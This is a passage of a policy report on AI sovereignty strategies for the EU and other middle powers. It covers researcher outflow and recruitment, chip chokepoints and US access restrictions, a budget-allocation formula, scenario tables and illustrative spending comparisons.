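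Applying foreign models depends much less on top-tier researchers. It mostly needs software and data professionals, and Germany has more than four of these for each top-tier researcher, but still too few overall. Interface reports about 109,000 unfilled posts for IT specialists in Germany, where more than 85% of companies say they cannot find enough skilled people. A hospital that cannot hire anyone to test and adapt a model will probably buy a finished American service, and then find it hard to switch if access is cut off.

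Outflow also leaves a bloc with less to offer its allies. Canada's researchers are part of what it brings to its partnership with Germany, but a German company can hire a Canadian who has moved to San Francisco without Ottawa's help. In Zeki's data, Canada had the second-largest net loss of talent in 2025, after India, but LinkedIn's data show it gaining people, so its position may be better than Zeki's figures suggest. Safety research is less exposed to outflow because a few dozen excellent people can make a difference, as they have at AISI.

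### Remedies and their results so far

The EU's main fund for attracting researchers is Choose Europe for Science, which it launched in May 2025 with €500 million. The Commission has raised the fund to €1.85 billion, and national and regional programmes add about €1 billion, according to Al Bayan's *قيود التصدير الأمريكية تشعل سباق السيادة التكنولوجية بأوروبا* (2026). The initiative has attracted more than 1,500 researchers.

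The researchers recruited through the initiative work in all fields, and some would have come anyway. If a tenth work on AI, the initiative brings in about 95 AI researchers a year. In the illustrative model, an extra 95 arrivals a year would eventually raise the stock of AI researchers by about 1,200, less than half the gain from reducing the outflow to 6%. The new funding is too recent to have had any effect.

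National programmes work on a smaller scale. *The New Brain Drain* (Greenwood, 2026) describes researchers who left American institutions for Austria on its APART-USA fellowship. There could be many more candidates. Bruegel (2025) estimated that up to a fifth of researchers at top American universities had studied in Europe, and cited a *Nature* poll in which three-quarters of respondents in the United States were considering leaving. Europe's gain in technology workers is still tiny, so most of them evidently stayed.

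Fortune (2025) objects that Europe needs closer links between universities and industry to give researchers a career after their grant, and that Europeans abroad are only a small fraction of the AI experts willing to move between countries. That small fraction is a reason to recruit more widely. India-trained people already make up 8.3% of the EU's AI workforce, up from 7.7% a year earlier, and the January 2026 trade agreement should make it easier for them to come. The EU could also recruit more women at home, since they hold only 21% of its top-tier AI jobs.

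For founders, the Commission wants to create EU Inc, an optional form of company with the same rules in every member state and online registration within 48 hours. It is also meant to simplify *share options*, which let employees buy shares later at today's price. Start-ups with little cash use options to compete with large companies' salaries. Some European countries tax options before employees have sold any shares, so employees can owe tax on money they may never receive. A common rule that taxed only the sale would fix this at little cost to governments. EU Inc is too new to have changed where founders go, and it would not give them the hundreds of millions of euros they now seek from American investors. CFG therefore considers a unified capital market more important, but thinks it is politically unlikely.

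Some prominent researchers have started companies in Europe without waiting for these reforms. Yann LeCun, the French pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. A well-known founder can therefore raise large sums for a European lab, though few people have LeCun's reputation.

American immigration policy may have done more to bring AI researchers to Europe than any European programme. Foreigners make up 67% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, so stricter rules affect much of the field. The June directive, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, gave foreign researchers another reason to wonder about their future in the United States. But Europe does not control this advantage. A new administration could drop the visa fee, and people who came to Europe only because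 of American immigration rules might then leave.

### What emigrants can bring back

People who work abroad learn things they could not learn at home and keep contacts with investors and former colleagues, so their departure is not always a permanent loss. Morris Chang spent 25 years at the American company Texas Instruments before he moved to Taiwan, where he founded TSMC in 1987. Europeans can also gain such experience without emigrating, as Mistral's three founders did at DeepMind and Meta in Paris before starting the company.

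Returners can make a large difference. Suppose the outflow in the model stays at 8%, but three in ten of those who leave eventually come back, in addition to the 700 other arrivals. The stock then settles at 700 ÷ 0.056 = 12,500, which is higher than if the outflow fell to 6% and nobody returned. A bloc might therefore do better by staying in touch with people abroad than by trying to stop them from leaving.

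Researchers need well-funded work to return to, however. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's initial capital, and a European researcher who has led training runs in California will want chips and a budget on a similar scale. Returning researchers' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Leicht expects them to bring back less in future, because American labs increasingly keep their teams separate and their AI agents do more of the work that employees used to learn from.

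## How the options compete for the same money, people and political goodwill

A bloc cannot fully pursue every strategy at once. An engineer who joins the AI Office cannot also work for the European Future AI Initiative, and a threat to withhold ASML's machines becomes weaker if a government makes it in every dispute. Some options do help one another, mostly because chips, data and skilled people are more useful together.

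### Where one option costs another

The EU's strict rules have so far had little effect on its access to American models, because companies decided where to sell and nearly always chose to sell in Europe. In June 2026 the White House took over that decision for two models. If it does so again, it can weigh European rules alongside its other complaints about Europe. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that compliance costs and fines could deter American investment in AI and help China catch up. These costs are small for the large American AI companies, but the argument makes a European safety law a matter of American security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the rules and seeking a global safety agreement despite American opposition.

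Buying American chips also puts pressure on the EU's freedom to regulate. The European Parliament ratified the trade deal with the United States in June by 440 votes to 151, but the vote left open whether Europe's digital laws would survive American trade pressure (Stan (2026), *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). A month later, American lawmakers urged Trump to investigate two of those laws under Section 301, a common first step towards tariffs (Stanciuc (2026), *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Washington had also sent the EU a one-page draft of an AI partnership. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the draft included both "pro-innovation" regulation and cooperation on exporting AI technology, and some member states feared that it would mainly promote American products.

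The EU's gigafactories will need most of their chips between about 2027 and 2030, when the Commission will also be bringing its first cases against American developers. A US threat to withhold chips loses much of its force once the machines are running, so the EU will be most exposed just as it tries to show that it can enforce its rules.

The options also compete for the use of chokepoints. Leicht's frontier project would use them to keep Nvidia's chips coming, which leaves little to trade for access to American models. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, proposes that middle powers first pool their chokepoints to bargain for access, and build a model only if that fails. Both plans would probably fail because Washington would get members to drop out one at a time, but under the bargaining plan they would find this out before anyone had spent $500 billion.

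This is a good argument about what the trial would require, but the trial would still carry a risk. Leicht's coalition would ask Washington only to keep selling chips, while guywj's would ask for models that Washington may regard as weapons. If the coalition broke up over the harder demand, it would show that its threats were empty. CFG suggests that Europe could use its leverage a little at a time by preparing smaller responses, such as limiting access to joint chip research or holding back software updates, and compensating the companies that lost revenue.

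Cheap foreign models take customers away from local developers. Governments can respond by making their own offices buy local, but in *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns that this can leave businesses and public bodies with inferior tools. He says French civil servants spend the first five minutes of a meeting trying to log in to a state-approved video service, then phone each other instead. He thinks believing that a local champion will reach the frontier may be even more dangerous, because such a project fails very slowly. While it does, a minister who has put a few hundred million euros into it can always respond to a crisis by saying that the project is working on it.

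It helps to ask which risk the local product is meant to reduce. Leicht separates three:

| Risk | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers a weaker version | Software that works with several models |
| The supplier is short of computing power and serves others first | Contracts with hosts in several countries, some domestic chips |
| The supplier or its government ends access | Secure data centres and a fallback model |

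Only the last of these gives a government much reason to pay for a local model, and only for services that have to keep running. A ministry that mainly fears price rises needs good contracts and software, which are far cheaper than a local model.

The more a bloc builds foreign models into its economy, the more it loses if its access is cut off. A bloc that spends heavily on adoption therefore has reason to spend a little on fallbacks too.

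### Where one option helps another

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes national AI capacity as a system limited by its scarcest input. A country with plenty of chips can expand its capacity for a while, then stall for lack of electricity, cooling water or skilled staff. Some inputs also take longer to obtain than others, so a government that waits for a shortage before acting will be late.

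Chips and researchers are the clearest example. Access to a large cluster gives researchers a reason to stay, and a cluster without enough skilled users wastes money. By the rough figures above, a gigafactory's machines and buildings cost about €900 million a year. Leaving half the capacity idle would waste €450 million a year, enough to employ 1,500 researchers at €300,000 each, including employment costs.

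### A formula for dividing the budget

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn these choices into a planning problem. Both work for the consulting company Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. They divide sovereignty into four pillars: data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M), and norms (N), which means fitting AI to local languages and values. A government scores between 0 and 1 on each, and its overall score is a weighted average:

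S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

The weights add up to 1 and express what the government cares about. Spending x on a pillar raises its score with diminishing returns. For data, compute and norms the formula is

score = 1 − e^(−ax)

where a measures how much the country gets for its money. Control over models has an extra term, θDC, because it also depends on having data and compute together. If either is zero, the term disappears. Total spending cannot exceed the budget.

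The government should then divide the money so that the last euro adds the same amount to S in every pillar. If one pillar offered more, moving a euro there would raise the total. For norms, the condition is

α × w₄ × a × e^(−ax) = μ

where α is the importance of sovereignty relative to openness, and μ is the value of a euro of public money in its best other use. For compute, w₂ becomes w₂ + w₃θD, so good data make chips more worth buying.

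A bloc with a small budget should drop some options entirely instead of funding a smaller version of each. Suppose a bloc cares equally about data and compute, ignores the extra term, and has a = 0.3 for data and 0.1 for compute, with spending in billions of euros. With €10 billion, it should spend about €5.2 billion on data and €4.8 billion on compute. With €3 billion, it should spend everything on data, because the last euro spent there still adds more (0.12) than the first euro spent on compute would (0.10).

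Openness (O) also runs from 0, complete isolation, to 1. Its benefits, such as access to foreign models and research, grow more slowly as it increases, while the exposure it brings grows steadily:

benefit = g × ln(1 + kO), cost = pO

If λ is the government's sensitivity to that exposure, the best level is

O* = (1 − α)g ÷ (λp) − 1/k

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. With α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 10 and λp = 0.5, the best level is 0.9. If a cut-off makes the government twice as worried about exposure, it falls to 0.4.

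Singh and Sengupta conclude that full openness or complete isolation is rarely best and that most countries should choose "managed interdependence". That may well be true, but the formula does not prove it, because the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In the same example, a λp of 0.25 would lead to full openness and a λp of 5 to complete isolation.

### Where the formula fails

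Every curve in the model is steepest at the start, so the first euro always buys the most, whereas early spending on a frontier project buys the least. If the model's curve were fitted to Leicht's project so that $500 billion bought 95% of the result, it would show €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) buying about 19%. That money would actually buy a model well behind the frontier and no protection if access to the frontier closed.

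The rule also fails in the opposite direction. If a project produces nothing useful until it is complete, the first euro adds nothing, so a planner who looks only at the next euro will never start, however valuable the finished model would be. The planner should instead compare the whole project with everything else the same money could buy, then fund all of it or none. Leicht reaches the same conclusion without the mathematics.

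Other options have thresholds too, but much lower ones. A gigafactory costs €4–5 billion, and a testing body needs a few dozen good people. The EU can easily meet both thresholds, so the rule of equal returns works reasonably well for any money or staff it adds beyond them.

The model also treats openness as separate from the pillars, although for Europe, buying Nvidia chips raises both the compute score and exposure. The budget leaves out people and political goodwill, which money can only partly replace. The EU could double the AI Office's budget and still fail to find the staff. Finally, the model doesn't include the US government or anyone else who might react to the planner's decisions.

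### Three futures

The value of each option depends on who can use the best models and how fast they improve. They may stay available to any paying customer, or the United States may reserve them for itself and a few partners. Progress may also slow enough for others to catch up.

| Option | Frontier stays open | Frontier restricted | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules on developers | Gains a say over models; loses some early releases | Loses goodwill it needs for access; has fewer new models to regulate | Gains time to enforce, and more suppliers to choose from |
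| Large domestic compute | Gains capacity; pays more than American users do | Gains a fallback if the chips arrived first | Loses money if demand falls, though chips stay useful longer |
| Joint frontier project | Loses up to $500 billion on something it could import | Gains its own access if it finishes in time | Gains a good model, but cheaper followers get there too |
| Fast follower | Gains a model for confidential work; loses most customers to imports | Gains cover for routine work, not for cyberdefence | Gains most, because it catches up |
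| Applying foreign models | Gains most | Loses access to better models; keeps its data and skills | Gains steadily as use spreads |
| Aligning with Washington | Gains little it could not buy | Gains access if chosen; loses freedom to disagree | Loses freedom for little in return |
| Alliance of middle powers | Gains better prices | Gains bargaining power; loses members to American offers | Gains a larger market for its own systems |
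| Testing and safety research | Gains influence over developers | Loses access to some models; keeps skills that partners want | Gains methods for securing widespread open models |
| Hiring and keeping experts | Gains better buyers and regulators | Gains people who can run the fallback | Gains developers who can catch up |

Hiring experts, building up testing and safety research, and keeping a modest reserve of chips for essential services are useful in all three futures. So is adoption, if users can switch models. The case for a very large compute programme depends on access to frontier models being restricted or demand growing rapidly. The joint frontier project is clearly worthwhile in only one future, and alignment is worthwhile mainly in that same future.

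Developers have financial reasons to keep the frontier open. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by Willison (2026), points out that they recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, and that their enormous spending on data centres depends on having customers worldwide. But a government worried about security can override these incentives, as one did for 18 days in June. During that period, the EU and the United States discussed an access scheme for "trusted partners", according to Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026), a Dutch summary of a Financial Times report. Such a scheme would benefit Europe if it were included, but it would also make restrictions easier to impose, because Washington could limit a model without angering its closest allies. Progress showed no sign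 of slowing in 2026, so that column matters mainly for investments meant to last a decade.

### What CFG and CERRE recommend

CFG did a similar exercise with five futures, from a plateau to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. Seven of its staff rated more than forty measures, and it kept the twenty that did well across the board. It calls six of them very urgent:

- a unified European capital market
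- government experts on near-industry pay
- zones with fast permits for data centres
- AI-based cyberdefence for critical infrastructure
- research on making models harder to misuse
- basic safety science

This agrees with the table above on experts and safety, and adds the data-centre zones. They would put new sites where strong grid connections already exist, for example at closing coal plants with 500–1,000 MW. That would address Europe's worst bottleneck at very little public cost.

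CFG's list is less helpful to a government that cannot afford everything on it. CFG warns against picking single items because they depend on one another, but it also says that its method does not capture how one option changes the value of another. A measure can be useful in every future and still be a poor use of additional money. For example, CFG's proposed "CERN for AI" rates well in all five futures as a research institute, but it would compete for scarce researchers with the AI Office, the European Future AI Initiative and any fast follower.

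CERRE classifies governments by how much control the state has and how concentrated private power is. The AI Act puts the EU among those that regulate a few powerful companies strictly. To move the EU towards a market with many competing suppliers, CERRE recommends moderate rules, competition law and cooperation with other middle powers. It also wants the EU to promote open models and interchangeable AI that ordinary companies can use as one input among many.

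These measures need little public money but a lot of political goodwill, since the competition cases would mostly be against American companies. They suit a future in which the frontier stays open or progress slows, because many suppliers can then offer models that are good enough. They would do much less if the frontier closed, because European competition law cannot make an American company sell a model that its government has told it to withhold. CERRE and CFG agree on working with other middle powers and simplifying European rules, which are probably the least controversial parts of both lists.

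### Three ways to spend €30 billion

Suppose the EU had €30 billion of public money to spend over four years, about as much as it hopes to raise from all sources for the gigafactories. Based on the figures for Leicht's project and the gigafactories, a Blackwell-class chip costs roughly €100,000, including its share of the building.

| € billion | Mostly compute | Mix | Mostly adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
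| Compute | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Researchers and engineers | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Testing and evaluation | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Adoption and procurement | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Chips this buys | 270,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |

The mix's €8 billion for staff would pay about 6,700 people €300,000 a year, or about 700 people at the rates Leicht expects for a frontier lab. Its €2 billion for testing would fund work on more than six times the scale of Britain's AISI.

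The numbers used here to compare the three are illustrative assumptions. Each euro spent on adoption adds 30 cents a year to the economy, and frontier access is worth €170 billion a year. In a cut-off, the fallback would be worth 40% as much as frontier access without any programme, 60% with mostly adoption, 75% with mostly compute and 80% with the mix. The mix does best because it pays for people who can test open models and move services onto them, and because the first 50,000 chips do more good than the next 50,000. The cut-off formula then gives the expected saving for a cut-off lasting a year.

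| Benefit per year (€ billion) | Mostly compute | Mix | Mostly adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly chance of a cut-off | 6.6 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| 25% yearly chance of a cut-off | 15.5 | 18.5 | 15.1 |

The mostly-adoption budget falls from first place to last as a year-long cut-off becomes more likely. The mixed budget overtakes it when the chance of a cut-off passes 15%. One 18-day suspension is far too little evidence to tell whether the true chance is above or below 15%, so reasonable people who agree about AI can still disagree about the whole budget.

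The result is almost as sensitive to how much the newest model matters. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that, in most uses, moving from a six-month-old model to the latest one adds little. For example, a tax authority trying to catch fraud is held back by its procedures, its data and internal resistance, and a smarter model fixes none of these. If this halved the losses that a fallback could prevent, the chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 30% for the mix to be the better choice. But older models still need chips to run on, so the argument is no reason to cut the last €5 billion of compute.

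Spending on adoption may also return less than expected. If ministries bought licences that nobody used, so each euro returned 15 cents a year instead of 30, the mix would be the better choice at any probability above 7.5%.

The mostly-compute plan doesn't come first in either case. At a 10% chance of a cut-off, it would beat the mix only if its extra 120,000 chips raised the fallback above 85%. That could happen if AI agents took over so much work that chips ran short everywhere. Private money further weakens the case for the mostly-compute plan. If investors paid two-thirds of the cost, as the gigafactory tender expects, €5 billion of public money would buy 150,000 chips, and the adoption plan would gain the most because it starts with the fewest chips. The comparison leaves out the worldwide benefits of safer models, which would count in favour of the mix.

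### Blocs with smaller markets and no chip chokepoint

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has an economy about a fifth the size of the EU's, and the African Union's is about a seventh. Budgets in proportion to the EU's €30 billion would be about €6 billion for ASEAN and a little over €4 billion for the African Union. A single gigafactory would use up most or all of either budget. These blocs therefore meet the threshold problem much earlier than the EU does and have to drop more options.

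Public money also costs more to raise for many members of non-leading blocs. Singh and Sengupta cite estimates that raising one rupee of public money costs the Indian economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. With their parameter α set at 0.7, they calculate that each rupee spent on AI would have to return between 2.2 and 3.1 rupees. They advise India to adapt models for health, farming and welfare programmes rather than try to build a frontier model.

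Bargaining is also harder. Malaysia assembles and tests many chips, but other places can assemble them too, and the cobalt that Congo dominates in mining goes mostly into batteries. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that countries without the leverage of the Netherlands, Japan or Korea could tie their established industries to American developers, who want data, financing and help with supply chains. Malaysia, with its electronics cluster, could do this more easily than a country with few large companies.

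Neither bloc can fine a developer as the European Commission can, and a company would lose little revenue by leaving a small market. But both can benefit from European enforcement without paying for it. If the EU makes a developer test a model before release, buyers in Jakarta and Nairobi usually get the same tested model. They would still have to ask for the filters and documentation in their contracts, because a company can easily limit those to Europe.

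Open-weight models matter more to these blocs than to the EU. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training models, a "Compute South" with chips only for running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Limits on open models would push many countries to send their data to foreign providers. If Europe pressed for such limits on safety grounds, it could therefore lose the support of governments it wants in a global agreement.

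Language gives smaller blocs a reason to build some models of their own. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, cite claims that SEA-LION, a family of models backed by Singapore's government, handles Indonesian languages better than leading commercial models. Singapore and Rwanda have written an AI playbook for small states, in which they favour pooling demand and talent. Yew and colleagues warn that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models, and compare these deals to the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights in the Middle East. A government can protect itself in these deals, as with American export packages, by insisting on the right to run other models.

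A shared cluster for running open models is affordable. At €100,000 a chip, €500 million would buy 5,000 Blackwell-class chips. Under the assumptions used for the gigafactories, these chips could produce nearly 50,000 tokens a day for each of 10 million teachers, nurses and officials. In much of Africa, finding reliable electricity for the chips would probably be harder than finding the money.
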